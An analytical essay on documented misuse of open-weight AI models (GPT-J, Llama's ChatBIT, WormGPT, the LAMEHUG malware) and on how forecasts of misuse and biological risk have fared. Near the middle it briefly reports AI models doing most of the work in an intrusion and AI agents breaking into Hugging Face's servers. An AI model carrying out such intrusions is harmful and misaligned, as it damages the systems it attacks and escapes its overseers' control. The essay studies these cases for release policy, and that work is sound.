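In June 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, had decided as a student in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, but had since come to favour release. He argued that safety researchers needed large models to study, that OpenAI had already shown with GPT-3 that such models were possible, and that well-funded groups could build their own anyway. EleutherAI warned that GPT-J might produce offensive text and advised people to check its outputs before using them.

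A year later Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, revealed that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from 4chan's political board, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He had then used bots to post more than 30,000 messages there without disclosing that they were machine-written. Hugging Face blocked access to the fine-tuned model, but other people already had copies. The link to GPT-J is well established because Kilcher disclosed it himself. Some forum users had noticed a suspicious number of posts from one source, but they could not tell which model wrote them.

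The evidence linking GPT-J to a more serious case is much weaker. In July 2023, 25 months after the model's release, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a paid chatbot that a seller was advertising to criminals on a hacking forum. SlashNext had it write a message pressing an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice and found the result persuasive. The seller said he had built the service on GPT-J and trained it on material about malicious software.

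Nobody seems to have independently confirmed that WormGPT was built on GPT-J. Customers could only send requests to the service, so they could not compare its weights with GPT-J's. The seller also had a commercial reason to describe his product as a specially trained model, since customers might pay less for somebody else's chatbot with different instructions. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined newer services that used the WormGPT name and found that they ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. That does not disprove the original claim about GPT-J, but it shows that criminal services sold under the same name can run on different models.

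In 2019, OpenAI's staff warned that somebody might build a service for people too unskilled to misuse GPT-2 on their own. They were right about the kind of actor but could not say when one would appear. WormGPT, which resembles the service they described, appeared about four years later and was built on a different model.

### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

Meta's terms for Llama, released in February 2023, allowed only non-commercial research, but Meta could not enforce them once the weights leaked.

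In June 2024, 16 months after Llama's release, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions built on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount by the standards of the field. Reuters drew attention to the paper that November and reported that some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

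There is little reason to doubt that ChatBIT was built on Llama, since Chinese military researchers would gain nothing by falsely crediting an American company. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT performed well but did not explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not establish whether the army had put it into service. Meta replied that any such use broke its rules, and that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the second claim is plausible.

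Whether this counts as misuse depends on who is judging. It violated Meta's terms and alarmed American politicians, but a Chinese officer would call it ordinary military research.

### Qwen2.5-Coder and the LAMEHUG malware

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing software, in November 2024 under a standard open-source licence that did not restrict what people could use the model for.

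On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government authorities (The Hacker News, 2025). The senders had used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The attachment contained a new malicious program, LAMEHUG, which collected information and documents from the victim's computer and sent them to the attackers. Unusually, the program relied on a language model to write its commands. CERT-UA published its account, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July, eight months after the model's release.

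It is well established which model the malware used. LAMEHUG sent its requests to a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder on Hugging Face's hosted service, and MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' tools, lists the same model and service. The attackers' identity is less certain. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency to which CERT-UA belongs, links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not give its reasons for the attribution.

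The attackers did not need their own copy of the weights, although people sometimes treat this as a case of escaped weights. They used a service whose operator could, in principle, see their requests and cut them off. If they had run the model on a rented server, investigators might have found a program that contacted an unknown machine and never learned which model it used.

### The lags compared

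The table counts the months from each model's release until the use became publicly visible.

| Model and release | Use | Visible by | Lag in months | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Nude images of celebrities | August 2022 | 0 | Posts by users |
| Stable Diffusion | Child abuse imagery | June 2023 | 10 | Specialists' reading of offender forums |
| Stable Diffusion | Jump in deepfake models | August 2024 | 24 | Weak, since Flux appeared that month |
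| GPT-J, June 2021 | Forum bot | June 2022 | 12 | Its maker's account |
| GPT-J | WormGPT | July 2023 | 25 | Its seller's claim |
| Llama, February 2023 | ChatBIT | June 2024 | 16 | Its makers' paper |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, November 2024 | LAMEHUG | July 2025 | 8 | Requests sent by the malware |

Misuse may be arriving faster with each generation of models, but the lags of 25, 16 and 8 months for WormGPT, ChatBIT and LAMEHUG cannot establish this. Any misuse reported so far for a recent model has a short lag, because there has not been time for a longer one. As of October 2026, Qwen2.5-Coder has been public for only 23 months, so a lag as long as WormGPT's is not yet possible for it, while GPT-J has been public for 64 months.

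Nobody can calculate a probability of misuse from this table either, because it includes only models whose misuse somebody noticed. Most models on Hugging Face have no known history of misuse, either because nobody misused them or because nobody found out. In the cases that did surface, someone revealed the model. Kilcher made a video, WormGPT's seller advertised, ChatBIT's makers published a paper, and LAMEHUG's developers built the requests into a program that they sent to their victims. Careful fraudsters don't reveal their models in these ways, so their misuse is less likely to appear in the table.

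A few cases can still refute a general rule. GPT-J, for example, disproves the claim that a model with no reported misuse in its first eleven months will stay that way. But nobody appears to have monitored GPT-J systematically during those months. Its history therefore shows that a lack of reports can end suddenly, which is a weaker finding than if misuse had appeared after proper monitoring found none.

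The lags also combine separate delays:

lag = time until misuse begins + time until somebody notices + time until they make it public

CERT-UA publicly disclosed LAMEHUG one week after the first reports reached it, but the attackers may have used the program elsewhere before then. ChatBIT's makers must have started work some time before their paper appeared, and a major news agency did not report it until more than four months later.

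A ten-month lag between a model's release and the first report of misuse can arise in two ways. Offenders may begin misusing the model in the third month, while analysts first look in the right place in the tenth. A developer with better sources could then have found the misuse seven months earlier. Alternatively, offenders may begin in the tenth month, after a new tool appears, and analysts may notice at once, in which case earlier monitoring would have found nothing. The table does not distinguish these cases, and the IWF's record from 2023 probably contains some of both.

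### Added harm, or only use

The attackers behind LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder in a real theft, but the marginal risk from the model was probably small. Attackers were stealing documents with ordinary malware long before language models could write code, and a programmer could have put suitable commands directly into the program. Having a model write them may have made the malware harder to recognise, but many other models could have done the same in July 2025.

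ChatBIT is similar. By June 2024 Chinese companies had published capable models, including earlier versions of Qwen, so the researchers would have had good substitutes without Llama. The paper also provides no evidence of harm, since nobody outside the project knows whether the army used the chatbot. Llama may have saved the researchers some time in 2023, when there were fewer alternatives.

WormGPT was a criminal service with paying customers, and it may well have helped some of them commit fraud. SlashNext showed what it could write but did not trace any losses to it. Even if WormGPT was built on GPT-J, as its seller claimed, better open models were available by July 2023, including the leaked Llama. Later services under the same name did not use GPT-J.

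In the case of Kilcher's bot, it is clear which model was used and what was done with it. The bot sent thousands of abusive messages to forum users, who took it for a person. But most of them had gone there to read such messages, and someone could probably have built a cruder version of the bot with GPT-2 or one of EleutherAI's earlier models.

The case for added harm is strongest for Stable Diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues reached the same conclusion about non-consensual images in 2024. When Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, the leading alternatives were closed models with filters, and specialists found that offenders preferred it because they could run it without filters. The victims include real children whose images offenders used for training, and thousands of women whose likenesses were used to make models without their consent.

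Once Flux was available, people who wanted to make deepfakes no longer needed Stable Diffusion, and many switched. The harm that the 2022 weights add today is therefore likely to be much smaller than the total in the IWF's latest figures. The weights probably added the most harm in the first two years, while people were learning to adapt the model and had few alternatives. How much of that harm Stability AI could have prevented by keeping the weights private depends on how soon someone else would have published a comparable model, which nobody can now know.

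## How forecasts of misuse have fared

Without data about later years, a developer has to rely on people's judgement of how others will misuse a model, and that judgement has a mixed record. Critics warned in August 2022 that people would use Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people, which happened within days. Other warnings came true years later than predicted, or have not come true yet.

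A forecast can be right about the kind of misuse, its date or its scale without being right about the other two. Suppose someone predicted in 2019 that criminals would use language models for fraud. A single case would confirm the kind, but checking the date requires knowing when the practice began, and checking the scale requires a count of victims or losses. In the formula for total misuse, the kind determines which sum the developer should calculate, the date determines which terms are large, and the scale is the total.

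The kind of misuse is also the easiest thing to predict correctly, because people rarely attach a deadline to it. A forecast like "Somebody will use this to write spam" can come true in any year and with any model, so a good record of predicting kinds of misuse is evidence of less forecasting skill than it seems.

### What OpenAI feared and what it found

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 as a hosted service. It had written its rules and built its detection system mainly for the dangers it had identified in its research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model for writing code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had since stopped "hundreds of actors" attempting a much wider range of misuse, such as spam promoting dubious medical products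 and role-play of racist fantasies.

The list of dangers that OpenAI published with GPT-2 in February 2019 included spam, so the company had foreseen at least one of these kinds of misuse but had ranked it too low. It describes some of the misuse it found as unanticipated, and some as anticipated but far more common than expected. The mistake slowed OpenAI's response to misuse for which it had no clear policy.

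OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI gave no counts by category, so outsiders cannot tell how much more common spam was than propaganda. OpenAI designed its detection system to find propaganda, which makes its report that other misuse was prominent more convincing. But the record covers only people who got access and whom OpenAI caught. A government's propagandists probably hide better than someone selling pills, and customers had to join a waiting list until shortly before the 2022 post.

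A provider that hosts its model sees users' requests, so it can notice misuse it was not looking for, change one rule for a few customers, compare the results and revise its priorities. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the general approach iterative deployment and contrasts it with the company's earlier caution over GPT-2.

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, the pill sellers would have run their own copies, so the company might have kept worrying mainly about propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that its lessons applied mostly to hosted services, though it expected some to help developers considering an open release. These developers can start from the misuse that hosted providers have reported, which is probably a better guide than speculation. The proportions of each kind of misuse may still differ, because people banned from a hosted service have the most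 reason to switch to a model they can run themselves.

### GPT-2 after five years

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark (2024) revisited OpenAI's list of feared misuses and concluded that all of them had happened, but mostly much later and with significantly better systems. He also thought they had mattered less than OpenAI expected, at least up to June 2024. He considered the most disruptive use of language models to be the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

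He concluded that people like him have a "poor record" of predicting when misuse will happen, how much there will be and how severe its effects will be. For a release decision, it also matters which model people misuse. A forecast that criminals would use language models for spam was correct, but a forecast that they would use GPT-2 for it on a large scale would have been mostly wrong. Keeping GPT-2 private for good would have prevented little of the spam that followed.

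Clark thinks the error arose partly because he and his colleagues asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse became common only when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let ordinary people use the technology, and he sees the same pattern in image generators.

Costs may be easier to predict. To be cautious, Clark doubles public estimates of the cost of training GPT-2, which gives $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. The cost fell 200-fold in five years, or nearly threefold every year. An analyst who knew the trend could estimate when a student or a small criminal group would be able to afford such a model, but not whether they would want one.

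Clark also regrets that OpenAI did too few experiments to support its list. It had tested whether readers believed synthetic news stories but had no comparable evidence about impersonation. He suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged others to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong, though nobody can test this.

His essay is a participant's recollection and contains no counts of misuse, so "less significant" is an impression. It is fairly credible, because he was criticising his own work. He also used it to question proposals that would make large open models harder to deploy, although his employer sold access to closed ones. The only 2019 recommendation he still fully endorsed was that governments should monitor AI's spread, effects and capabilities.

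### Fears that came true, and fears without evidence so far

Forecasters were most clearly right about fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, describes executives who approved transfers of millions after criminals impersonated someone they trusted, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to criminals posing as relatives. OpenAI had listed impersonation as a possible misuse in 2019, but it had text in mind. Many of the later frauds used cloned voices, which listeners in one study mistook for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

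Abusive sexual imagery also appeared, as critics had predicted. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. But there are no reliable statistics on the total scale of either harm, because victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it and most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents. Nobody can therefore say how well anyone predicted the scale of even the two kinds of misuse that experts foresaw most clearly.

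The record on cyberattacks is more mixed. By early 2026 there was strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in attacks, and in November 2025 one developer had reported an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. So far AI had mainly helped attackers use existing methods faster or at larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not establish whether attacks had become more damaging overall, because an increase in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. It also noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. That statement soon became a poor basis for forecasting, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers five months later.

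Propaganda was among OpenAI's main fears in both 2019 and 2020. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda increased agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. But by February 2026 there was little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only around 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

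A likely reason is that getting propaganda in front of readers often costs more than writing it, and a better language model does not necessarily help with distribution. But the evidence on open weights has gaps. AI companies can investigate only the services they run, and text that passes for human writing will not appear in the 1 per cent. The forecasters were right about what the models could write, but their prediction of a large effect remains unconfirmed.

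In an early warning about biological weapons, Soice and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training. They had studied how people use the models to look for information about dangerous pathogens, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that they did not compare the models with an ordinary internet search. When the RAND Corporation made that comparison with 45 participants, the plans of groups with a language model did not score significantly higher. In 2025, however, Anthropic found that a model gave substantial help on a planning task, so the evidence is now mixed.

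### The survey on biological risk

Forecasts can be tested more strictly when they include numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. More than half of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

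The main question was the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, which the median expert put at 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked for a new estimate under each of thirteen abilities that language models might acquire. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out what went wrong in laboratory experiments.

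Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, two months after the survey closed and at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

The two estimates were consistent with that mistaken date. Call the epidemic E and the test result C. The rules of probability require

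P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

A forecaster who puts P(E) at 0.3 per cent and P(E | C) at 1.5 per cent must give C at most a 20 per cent chance, because P(E | C) × P(C) cannot exceed P(E). Once C happens, the forecaster should raise the estimate for E to 1.5 per cent. TIME reported the result as this kind of increase, under a headline that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

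People do not always update as they said they would. When the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters some months after o3 passed the test, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The new group may have had different views from the start, and some may not have known about o3. Forecasters may also see a test as a weaker sign of danger once a model has passed it years early. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

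Events will not show which estimate is right, because a single year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely under either one. By the rule of three, the world would have to go about 200 years without such an epidemic before anyone could reject an annual risk of 1.5 per cent.

In the same survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. With a combined set of safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and make it harder to bypass the models' refusals, and companies that make DNA and similar material to order would have to screen their customers and orders.

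The institute's summary gives no separate figure for closed weights, which a developer needs when deciding whether to publish. Closing the weights would matter little if screening alone brought the risk down to 0.5 per cent, but if screening brought it down only to 1.1 per cent, most of the reduction would depend on measures that an open release makes impossible.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

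The second group of forecasters also had a question with a checkable answer, because the non-profit Active Site was running a trial of whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The trial is relevant to open weights because their users can also leave out such filters.

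Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters to predict both success rates before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column below is the second rate divided by the first.

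| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates. The virologists were furthest away, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, though the comparison is noisy with only 17 virologists. The virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. That estimate matches the ratio the virologists predicted, and even the overall forecast of 2.3 lies just inside the range. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many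 beginners would succeed, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the relative effect.

There were also signs that language models helped modestly. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. However, the models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

In 2025, experts expected models to pass a written test at least five years later than they did, while forecasters expected beginners to have much more practical success than they had. No single correction, such as assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts think, would have improved both forecasts.

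After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 9 raised them and 30 left them unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They also predicted that only 7 per cent of beginners with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat with 2026 models, so these forecasts remain untested.

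### Conditions instead of dates

A forecast of how much the risk will rise if a particular event happens is useful even when its author doesn't know how soon the event will come. A developer who relied on the survey's dates in February 2025 would have treated expert-level help with virology as a problem for the 2030s, but the survey's conditional forecasts would have given that developer a reason to reconsider in April. In August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, which came close to o3 in biology after fine-tuning.

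A conditional forecast works only if the condition is a good sign of the harm, and passing a written test may not be. Parry and colleagues therefore asked forecasters about future results of the laboratory trial. If a quarter of beginners succeeded with language models and only 5 per cent without them, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded with the models, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

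*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar condition. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and if a study of attack planning also found a significant effect. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, though the estimate is highly uncertain. Active Site's trial allows a rough check of the first condition, since most of its participants were undergraduates. Its counts are compatible with an increase of up to about 7 points, so on this evidence the models of mid-2025 had not met that condition. But the trial's tasks only approximate the real one, and the result does not cover later models.

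*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to a whole chain of events. The analyst divides an attack into steps, chooses a measurable indicator for each, and asks experts to estimate the chance of success at several levels of that indicator. The analyst can then recalculate the risk from a new model's test scores. The experts are still guessing, but they do so before knowing which model will be judged, so a developer cannot easily adjust their estimates to suit a release it already wants.

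Good conditions can be slow to check. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer could screen each model with a quick written test and run a trial only if the result raised concern. It would have to complete the test and any trial before publishing the weights.

Some conditions can be met only after release, for example when a new tool lets beginners do more with old weights. The developer can still decide in advance whom to warn and which defences to call for, such as stricter screening of DNA orders. If OpenAI in 2019 or Z.ai in 2026 had named a result that would make it keep its weights private, outsiders could have checked whether the evidence met that standard, even if nobody could say when serious misuse would begin.
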